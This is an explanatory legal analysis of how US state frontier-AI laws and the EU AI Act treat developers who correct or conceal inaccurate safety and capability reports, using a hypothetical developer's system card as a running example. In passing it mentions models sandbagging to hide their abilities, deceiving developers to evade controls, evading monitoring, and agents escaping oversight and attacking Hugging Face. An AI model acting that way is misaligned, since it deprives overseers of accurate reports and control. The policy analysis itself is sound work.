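# How regulators treat AI developers who correct, or conceal, inaccurate safety and capability reports

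## What AI developers report, and how a report comes to be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about what the models can do, what harm they might cause and how the company limits that harm. They also send confidential documents to government offices. The leading developers began some of this reporting voluntarily. In 2025 California passed a law requiring it, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own version. Some of these reports turn out to be wrong, and a regulator then has to decide whether the error broke the law, whether the developer had to correct it, how much leniency a correction should earn, and how much more harshly to treat a company that knew about the error and kept quiet. Agencies that oversee nuclear plants, medicines, securities and taxes have made such decisions for decades,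 but these decisions are new in AI.

Accuracy matters because outsiders have little besides these reports to go on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a trust-but-verify approach of requiring companies to publish information, then building independent ways to check it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products are. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

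### Who reports what, and to whom

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. After amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 nearly word for word on what developers must report. Illinois calls for the same kinds of document. The EU uses a Code of Practice. Developers need not sign it if they can show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

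| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | Standing document, with a review at least yearly |
| Transparency report, usually part of a system card | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk from internal use | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: the state emergency agency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
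| Critical safety incident report | The same offices, and in Illinois also the attorney general | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Serious incident report | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

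A frontier AI framework contains the developer's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and the developer must follow them. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A system card is the long report published with a new model. Much of the information the law requires in it is basic (release date, languages, intended uses), but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

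The public never sees the two kinds of filing that go to the state offices. California's emergency office, Cal OES, links to a portal for submitting both in confidence on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries of internal use exist because companies run their best models in-house before anyone else can test them. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They also note that the state laws leave developers wide discretion over what goes into these summaries. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about SB 53 and the EU code in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*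 Errors are hard to catch in a vague summary, and they add another reason to want specifics, which is that a disclosure creates a record against which people can check later claims.

The term "critical safety incident" is narrower than it sounds. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that gets into someone else's server without permission but harms nobody may well fall outside this definition.

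The EU's Model Report is much more detailed. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The signatory must also provide all evaluation results relevant to the risks, describe how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. A regulator has some chance of spotting a bad test from the raw samples, but almost none from a four-line summary.

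### Six kinds of error

Even careful people will make some errors in these reports, because the evaluation methods are young. Bommasani and colleagues described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The errors differ considerably in kind, but a hypothetical developer, Wexcombe, could make all of them in one system card.

The simplest error is clerical. Someone swaps two digits, and Wexcombe reports its model's score on a virology exam as 12 percent when the spreadsheet has 21.

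A report can also be wrong because the test was flawed. Wexcombe sets the model to break into a practice computer network, and it fails all 20 attempts because a misconfigured firewall has cut the network off. After an engineer fixes the firewall, the model succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts. Readers of the card would struggle to notice the flaw, however thorough the card looked. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may pass off a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, when the score measures only the documentation.

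In the third case, the test works but the conclusion is still false. Wexcombe asks its model to plan a difficult piece of laboratory work, allows one attempt without a search tool, and gets nonsense. A customer who allows fifty attempts and a search tool gets a usable plan. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and Wexcombe did too little of it before writing that the model "cannot" do the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that a low score is often ambiguous. The model may be weak, the elicitation may be weak, or the developer may not have tried hard enough to get past safeguards that lowered the score (a model that refuses every question scores zero until somebody finds a way round the refusals). A model may also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which is called "sandbagging" and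 which Delaney and colleagues list among the risks of internal use. Wexcombe could then publish a false statement without any human having made an obvious mistake.

Fourth, a developer may overstate what a safeguard covers. Wexcombe writes that a filter screens all requests for dangerous biological information, but the filter runs only on the chat app, not on the connection business customers use to reach the same model.

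A selective summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Wexcombe hires two outside firms to attack its safeguards. One finds nothing, and the other gets through in an afternoon. The card describes the first firm's work at length and adds that "external evaluators" took part in testing. The state laws require summaries, so some selection is unavoidable. Redaction is treated differently under these laws. A developer that blacks out a passage, for instance to protect a trade secret, must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years, whereas an omission from a summary leaves no such record.

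Finally, a report can contain a known falsehood. Wexcombe's framework promises a particular test before every release. The team runs out of time to do the test, and the card lists it as done even though the head of safety knows it wasn't.

In the last case, unlike the other five, somebody at Wexcombe knew the truth. Any of the others would be the same kind of case if the person who approved the card had known it too, and the card's wording would be the same. A regulator starts with that wording, so it can't easily tell the cases apart. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements but exempt those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so applying them depends heavily on evidence inside the company.

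### Corrections and updates

All six of Wexcombe's statements were wrong when it published them, so fixing one of them is a correction. A statement can also be right when published and become outdated later. Suppose the card, published in March, also correctly reports the model's score on a chemistry exam. If Wexcombe adds a search tool in June and the score rises, the card needs an update rather than a correction, because the March score was accurate when published.

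The EU code uses the word "update" both for correcting a report that was wrong and for revising one that has become outdated. A signatory must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities have materially changed, and also when new developments suggest that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". It must attach a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, and readers will have to check the changelog to tell which kind of update it is. Incident reports are incomplete by design, so adding information to one later is not an admission of error. In the EU, a developer files a first report, further reports at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The state laws let a developer file an amended report if it learns more after the first.

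Elicitation can blur the line between a correction and an update. Suppose that in May researchers publish a new prompting method that brings out an ability no test available in March could have found. If Wexcombe had written "the model cannot do this", the sentence was always false and needs a correction. If it had written "our tests did not find this ability", the sentence is still true, and the discovery calls for an update. Developers therefore have a good and honest reason to prefer the second kind of sentence, though a regulator has some reason to be wary of a card that contains no other kind.

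### From statement to exposure

An error has a history, and the treatment it deserves depends on how far the history has run. Take Wexcombe's broken firewall.

- March 3: Wexcombe makes the statement. Its card reports 0 successes in 20 attempts.
- April 10: an engineer inside the company discovers the fault.
- May 2: the regulator relies on the card. It had been looking into the model's hacking ability, and it closes the inquiry.
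- June 1: the regulator, after a tip, asks Wexcombe about the test.
- June 15: Wexcombe replies. It either corrects the figure or conceals the fault.
- September 8: an outside researcher repeats the test on a working network and publishes the result. This is exposure.

Real cases will shuffle the order. Reliance often comes before discovery, and some errors never reach exposure at all.

On March 3 the only question about Wexcombe's conduct is whether it tested with reasonable care. From April 10 somebody at the company knows the number is false, and leaving it uncorrected is a choice. Whether the company itself knows is less clear if the engineer has told nobody. However, SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the law, and to pass those concerns to officers and directors at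 least quarterly, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. A one-paragraph correction on April 11 would have kept the regulator from closing its inquiry on the basis of a false number.

After May 2, a correction has to undo a decision based on the report as well as fix the report itself. Reliance is a looser idea in AI than in medicines, which an agency approves before sale. SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for approval, but a state office can still rely on a report when it decides what to investigate or pass on to other agencies. The EU's enforcers have been able to demand information or order a recall since August 2026, and they can rely on a report when they decide to do neither.

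After the regulator asks its question on June 1, a correction is weaker evidence of honesty, since Wexcombe may be coming forward only because it expects to be caught. Its reply is also a new statement. If Wexcombe repeats the zero, it does so knowing what the engineer found, so an innocent error in March becomes a deliberate one in June. By September 8, the regulator could learn almost everything in a confession from the researcher's paper.

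### The regulator's dilemma

Suppose the regulator fined Wexcombe for every error, corrected or not. The engineer's discovery on April 10 would then lead to a fine, and the company would soon learn not to recheck old tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that unless rules require documentation and outsiders scrutinize it, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger, because those records can sway a judge or jury against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds the same pattern in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others cannot learn from them. Extending this pattern to AI is an inference, but a reasonable one. SB 53 leaves a small opening for it, since the quarterly filing summarizes "any assessment" of internal risk, and a developer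 that assesses less has less to summarize. The framework duty counteracts this, because a large developer must set out how it assesses that risk and then follow that description.

Checking the firewall before release might take Wexcombe two days in the week of a launch. If a correction wiped out every penalty, the company would have less reason to do the check, because it could correct the card afterwards in ten minutes. A less scrupulous company could publish a number it knew to be false, benefit from it during the launch, and correct it only when somebody began to ask.

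Most proposals try to forgive some corrections and not others. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, or legal protection for those who disclose, so that risks surface early enough for someone to act. The signatories of the EU code take a modest step in the same direction by recognizing that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out firmer conditions. A company would receive reduced penalties or immunity if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, though certain serious or bad-faith cases would be excluded. Under those conditions, Wexcombe would have had a decent claim to leniency on April 11 if its engineer had found the fault in a routine audit. Its claim would have been poor by June 15, after nine weeks of silence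 and a letter from the regulator.

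## When an inaccurate report breaks the frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same rule about false statements by frontier AI developers. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its own frontier AI framework. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a wrong number in a system card is not automatically illegal. The rule first appeared in section 22757.12(e) of California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. New York adopted it in section 1421(4) of the amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois in section 10(f) of the Illinois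 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The six errors in the system card from Wexcombe, the hypothetical developer, probably would not all break this rule. Some may be too small to matter, and others may be excusable.

### Who must comply, and on what subjects

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the computing threshold, and its revenue matters only for the part of the rule about frameworks. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the New York amendments, says the law doesn't cover companies that only license, host or build on another company's model. A startup that sells a laboratory assistant built on Wexcombe's model and lies about its safety therefore breaks no frontier AI law. Neither does an outside firm that tests Wexcombe's safeguards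 and exaggerates what it did, though Wexcombe itself risks breaking the law if it repeats the exaggeration in its own card.

The rule forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but California and New York provide a civil penalty only for large developers, and so does the engrossed bill that the Illinois General Assembly published. This gap could matter because a well-funded young lab can afford a very large training run long before it has $500 million in revenue. Other laws, such as consumer protection laws, may fill the gap.

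One false report from a large company can break several laws at once. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions of who must comply "materially identical", so three attorneys general could each bring a case over the same false statement.

The rule covers much less than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. A catastrophic risk must reach the law's threshold for casualties or damage. It must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Wexcombe could lie about its chatbot's effect on teenagers, or about the quality of its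 medical advice, without breaking this rule.

A card that falsely denies any catastrophic risk should still count as a statement about catastrophic risk. A defendant might argue otherwise, since the definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". A court should have little trouble rejecting that argument, because it would exempt exactly the false reassurances that the rule exists to prevent.

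A developer can break the rule with a statement in any form, including a system card, a confidential quarterly summary, a blog post or an executive's remark to a reporter. Illinois doesn't require a framework until January 1, 2028, but that delay doesn't apply to its ban on false statements. A developer that already publishes a framework for California could therefore probably break the Illinois rule in 2027 by lying about that framework.

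### False, misleading and material

Some of Wexcombe's statements are plainly false, such as the virology score with swapped digits and the claim that a filter screens all requests.

A statement can also mislead without being false, as Wexcombe's card did when it described only the outside firm that had found nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a securities case, the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions using the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, and telling them nothing is a pure omission. The state AI laws forbid misleading *statements*, so by the same logic they cover half-truths but not pure omissions, such as a card that mentioned neither firm.

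None of the three laws defines "materially". Courts would probably borrow from federal law, which has two similar tests. In securities cases, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A false statement to the government is material if it was capable of influencing the agency's decision. Proof that the agency relied on the statement is not required, although reliance is good evidence of materiality. If a regulator closed an inquiry on May 2 because of Wexcombe's card, materiality would be very easy to prove.

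Under either test, whether the swapped digits matter may depend on the threshold in Wexcombe's framework. If the framework calls for extra safeguards once a model scores 50 percent on the virology exam, scores of 12 and 21 lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 20 percent, the typo hides that the model has crossed it. The broken hacking test is an easier case, since almost anyone would treat a model that breaks in 11 times out of 20 differently from one that never does.

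### What New York changed

As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, the RAISE Act said that a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents that the act required (section 1421(5), in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Hochul complained in a signing memorandum that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The March 2026 amendments dropped "knowingly" and "omissions" and added the good-faith exception.

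| | New York, 2025 text | California, Illinois and New York as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers, and only large ones for statements about their frameworks | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Subject | Documents required by the act | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the framework | Whatever the regulator requests |
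| Defect | False or materially misleading statements, and omissions | Materially false or misleading statements | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| State of mind | Knowledge | No knowledge needed, but an exception for good faith and reasonableness | Intent or negligence |

Removing "knowingly" is the largest change for a developer in Wexcombe's position. When Wexcombe published the card on March 3, nobody at the company knew that a misconfigured firewall had ruined the hacking test. Under the 2025 text, the zero in the card would have been lawful no matter how carelessly the team had worked. Under the amended text, not knowing is no longer enough. The zero was false and material, so publishing it was lawful only if doing so was both honest and reasonable. Honest people who took no care don't meet that standard. Neither does an executive who privately disbelieves a figure,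 even if it came from a test that looked sound.

A knowledge standard also gives developers a reason not to check whether their reports are accurate. If the law prohibits only knowing falsehoods, the two-day check of the firewall can only hurt Wexcombe's legal position. Under a reasonableness standard, Wexcombe may have to explain why it skipped the check.

What would count as reasonable is hard to predict because the science of evaluation is so young. A court would probably look at what the check would have cost, how serious the risk was and what other developers do, though common practice wouldn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American negligence case, the owners of two tugs lost because the tugs had no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to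 adopt an obvious precaution. If no other lab checked its firewalls, Wexcombe would have a decent argument, but not a complete defense.

In California, the exception gave developers more protection, because legislators added it to a flat ban on materially false or misleading statements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis, lists it among several concessions to the bill's opponents. New York added the exception but also removed "knowingly" from its ban, so developers there lost more protection than they gained. It's unclear whether anyone in New York's government intended this. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a preview of the amended act written in January, anticipated the lower penalties and the new oversight office but still described a ban on *knowing* falsehoods.

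In other respects the amendments helped developers. They cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed a duty to keep records of tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The loss of that duty may be serious, since a dispute about whether a test was reasonable depends on how the developer ran it. New York could restore some of the duty by regulation, because its oversight office can adopt rules as needed and consider further reporting requirements. DWT notes that California gave its own agency no such broad power.

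New York and Illinois have a stricter rule for one document, the disclosure statement in which a large developer gives its names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that includes false information can face a daily penalty until it corrects it. The text has no exception for good faith and does not require the error to be material.

### Who has to prove that a statement was reasonable

An attorney general would certainly have to prove that the developer made the statement and that it was materially false or misleading. None of the three laws specifies who must prove good faith and reasonableness.

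The California committee's analysis describes the amendment in one passage as "exempting" certain statements from the ban, and in another as clarifying what a materially false or misleading statement is. If the provision is an exemption, the developer probably has to prove that it qualifies, because California courts generally place that burden on whoever claims an exemption. The state's Supreme Court did so in *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a case about a different statute. If the provision is part of the definition, the attorney general has to prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable.

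Under the enacted text, the ban "does not apply to" such statements. Legislators usually write exemptions this way, so the developer probably bears the burden of proof. One could argue otherwise from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, where the legislature specified when the burden moves to the employer, and infer that it meant no such shift here. But the legislature may simply have relied on the ordinary rule, which would place the burden on the developer. New York and Illinois courts will have to decide the question for themselves.

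Who has the burden of proof would affect how companies keep records. If Wexcombe has to prove that it acted reasonably, it needs test logs, notes of who reviewed the results, and a record of how it resolved any doubts. If the attorney general has to prove that Wexcombe acted unreasonably, sparse records help Wexcombe, and companies again have an incentive to avoid creating evidence.

An attorney general might also try to get around the good-faith exception. SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and the exception doesn't cover that charge. Since a card must summarize the results of the developer's assessments, the state could argue that a card with a wrong result is not compliant. A court might well reject this argument, because it would make the exception nearly useless. The state would have a stronger case against a developer that failed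 to comply with its own framework, which the law also penalizes without a good-faith exception.

### Europe's rule about answers

The EU's rule applies mainly to developers' answers to regulators' requests. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the request must mention these fines. Article 99 has a similar rule for replies to national authorities.

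"Incomplete" covers silence as well as half-truths. The text has no equivalent of "materially", although the Commission must consider gravity and proportionality when it sets a fine. Negligence is close to the American idea of an unreasonable statement, but the burden is clearer because the Commission must find intent or negligence before it can fine anyone.

The rule less clearly covers a Model Report that a developer files without a request. Article 101 lists bad information together with failure to answer a request, so the rule most naturally covers only bad information given in an answer. A false Model Report could still help show that a developer neglected its duty to assess and reduce serious risks, which Article 101 also penalizes. The AI Office can also request the number from Wexcombe, and if Wexcombe again reports zero, the rule clearly applies.

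### How a risk rating can be false

Many of the most important sentences in a system card are opinions rather than measurements. For example, nobody can check "We judge the risk to be very low" against recorded data as they can an exam score. If opinions could never be false, developers would benefit, but everyone else would have some reason for concern.

The leading American case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can still break the law in three ways.

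A statement of opinion can mislead in three ways. First, the speaker may not hold the opinion. Second, the opinion may contain a false fact. The Court imagined an executive who believes that the company's televisions have the sharpest picture *because* they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If there is no such technology, the executive has misstated a fact, even if the belief is sincere. Third, the speaker may omit facts about the basis for the opinion. Someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company has looked into the question sensibly. If it never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, the sentence is misleading.

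The Court kept this last route fairly narrow. A speaker doesn't have to disclose every fact that contradicts its opinion, because reasonable readers know that forming an opinion involves weighing competing facts. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, the company wouldn't have to disclose the junior lawyer's doubts. Hedges and industry customs also affect what a reader will assume.

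*Omnicare* interpreted the Securities Act of 1933, so state courts don't have to follow it when they apply an AI law. But it fits rather well, because the provision at issue made a company liable for untrue and misleading statements without proof of intent, as the state AI laws do unless their exception applies.

Suppose Wexcombe writes in its March card: "Based on extensive testing, we judge the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack by this model to be very low." It bases this rating on the hacking test, in which the model succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts. Suppose Wexcombe's previous, weaker model had broken into the same practice network in 6 of 20 attempts, and in February an evaluator tells the team that the zero looks wrong.

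The evaluator has a good point. If the older model's true success rate was 30 percent and the new model had the same rate, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. Either the new model had become much worse at hacking or something was wrong with the test. Nobody yet knows about the firewall, but there is already a strong reason to investigate.

Whether Wexcombe breaks the law depends on what it does with the message.

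If the head of safety reads it, decides that the risk is probably moderate, and approves "very low" anyway, the opinion is insincere. It also wasn't given in good faith, so the exception doesn't apply.

If everyone senior instead sincerely believes the rating and nobody follows up, the embedded claim of "extensive testing" becomes hard to defend, because the rating depends on a single test that couldn't measure what it was supposed to. Wexcombe has also left out an important fact about the basis for its opinion, which is that it didn't investigate an obvious problem with its main test. A reader would assume that a frontier developer had done so before calling the risk very low. The exception probably fails too, because a check would have taken two days and the odds were a thousand to one that something had changed.

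If three senior engineers had instead spent a day examining the network, missed the firewall, and explained to the evaluator why they thought the result was sound, the evaluator would be in much the same position as *Omnicare*'s junior lawyer. The rating would still be wrong, but Wexcombe could reasonably have published it, so there would probably be no violation.

The easiest way for Wexcombe to protect itself would have been to add a sentence to the card: "This rating depends heavily on one test, and its result is surprising because an older model did better." In *Omnicare*, the Court similarly advised companies to disclose the basis for an opinion or make clear how tentative it is.

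The state laws don't specify whose belief counts as the company's in these cases. A court would probably look first at the people who approved the card, so one evaluator's doubts would not make Wexcombe insincere, though they would make it much harder for Wexcombe to argue that it had been reasonable.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without required safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which is the company's frontier AI framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with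 high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

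The critics rejected both parts of the defense. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that after reading the relevant documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't establish that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had itself said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

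The charge that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework is separate from any charge of dishonesty, though people tend to confuse the two. If the critics read the framework correctly and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely misread its own document. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the remaining questions are how autonomous the model was and whether the framework allowed the company to rely on proxy tests.

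A false-statement charge must satisfy each element of the rule. OpenAI is a large developer, and it made both statements, the explanation in the system card and the later assurance that it was complying, about its framework. The statements are probably material, since readers would think differently of the release if they believed OpenAI had skipped its own safeguards. Falsity is the difficult element, because a company's belief that it has complied with a text is almost exactly the kind of opinion at issue in *Omnicare*. Nothing in Nolan's report suggests that OpenAI disbelieved its own reading. The embedded facts are that OpenAI ran the proxy tests and that its experts agreed with the conclusion, and the reported criticism is about how much the tests could prove, not whether it ran them. As for the basis of the opinion, OpenAI told readers how it interpreted the framework and acknowledged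 that its measures of autonomy were imperfect.

The false-statement charge looks weak on this evidence. The non-compliance charge is stronger, though it depends on the exact words of the framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and they might be tempted to do the same here, since OpenAI wrote the framework alone. SB 53 contains no such rule. But without it, a developer with a vague framework would be safer than one with a clear framework, which can't be what the legislature wanted.

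No public ruling or enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but the case centered on a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) both list the claims as public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

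The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. That sounds like an SB 53 violation, but to use the law's false-statement rule, the state would have to connect those assurances to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A consumer-protection claim has no such threshold, which may be why the state chose it, although this is a guess.

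### Whether the rules teach companies to say less

The state laws punish false statements but mostly don't punish silence, so a cautious developer might decide to say as little as possible. A lawyer reviewing Wexcombe's card before publication might strike "very low", then the table of hacking results, then the paragraph about outside testers. The details that Wexcombe had volunteered would be the easiest to cut. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but gives no extra protection to those who do. New York strengthened the incentive to say little when it dropped "omissions" from its rule.

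The main reply is that a large developer can't cut everything, because leaving any required summary out of its transparency report is itself a violation. Its framework must also include certain contents, such as the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous and how it responds to them. Wexcombe's lawyer can remove the adjective, but the result of the hacking test has to stay in some form.

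New York and Illinois go a little further than California. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each required topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable so that others can verify them more easily. From 2028, it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with a full section of the act, including the false-statement rule. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which at Wexcombe could include the evaluator's message.

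Omnicare also raised a version of the objection, warning that companies would stop offering useful opinions. The Supreme Court was unconvinced, because people who sell shares have strong reasons to promote them. That reasoning applies less well to AI developers. They do want customers and governments to trust them, but a typical chatbot user studies the biological weapons section of a system card much less closely than a share buyer studies a company's prospects, so developers face less commercial pressure to keep the detail in.

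Developers can also meet the content requirements while disclosing little. A "summary" can be a single sentence, and "we tested the model for cyber risks and found nothing above our threshold" might be enough. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, so they can avoid mentioning catastrophic risk entirely. The state laws don't specify which tests a developer must run.

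Caution can remove some statements without making a report worse. If Wexcombe replaced "very low" with "0 successes in 20 attempts on one practice network, against 6 for our previous model", the statement would be both safer and more useful. The rule does damage when a developer cuts both the opinion and the evidence, and only the requirements on what a report must contain limit such cuts.

Those requirements are under threat. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. The company argues, among other things, that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court. If the judges rule broadly for the company, the disclosure requirements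 in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could be struck down too. The bans on false statements might well survive, since they don't force anyone to speak, and SB 53 allows a court to strike down one provision and keep the rest. Developers would then face no penalty for publishing nothing, but could still be penalized for a careless false statement about catastrophic risk.

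## The duty to correct, and why timing matters

When Wexcombe's engineer found the misconfigured firewall on April 10, the card on the company's website still reported 0 successes in 20 hacking attempts. The law may require Wexcombe to correct the card, and a correction may or may not remove any violation the company committed by publishing it. The state AI laws are weak on both points, while the EU's code is much stronger on the duty to correct. Nuclear, tax, securities and perjury law have dealt with late corrections for decades, but they disagree about when a correction comes too late.

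### What the state laws require after publication

California's SB 53 has one sentence about amending a filed report. A developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it "may file an amended report" (section 22757.13(c)(3) in AGORA's copy). The same words appear in section 1422(3)(c) of the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and in section 15(c) of the Illinois law as enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

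"May" is sensible for a report due within 72 hours, because developers will often have to file before they understand what happened, and a right to amend makes it safer to file early. But correction is also optional when a developer finds out that its first report was wrong. Suppose Wexcombe reports that a model evaded its monitoring for a day, then learns that the evasion lasted six weeks. It may tell the state office but doesn't have to. An attorney general could argue that the longer period contained further incidents, each needing its own report, but the success of that argument depends on how a court counts incidents.

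The state laws don't mention amending transparency reports. Once a developer has published one at release, it has no further duties for these reports until it releases a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, describes California's and New York's requirements for these reports as identical, so New York didn't add a duty to amend them.

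The legislatures expressly required developers to revise some documents. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. In New York and Illinois, it must also renew its disclosure statement whenever the information in it materially changes, and the penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day. Wexcombe could therefore owe $1,000 a day for a wrong office address, but no provision expressly requires it to correct the hacking result. Courts often infer from such a contrast that the legislature left the duty out on purpose.

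The quarterly summary of risk from internal use is probably not an exception. SB 53 mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but in context the phrase most naturally refers to updates to the filing schedule. A false summary is still likely to cause trouble within three months, because the developer will have to either repeat the error in the next one or drop it.

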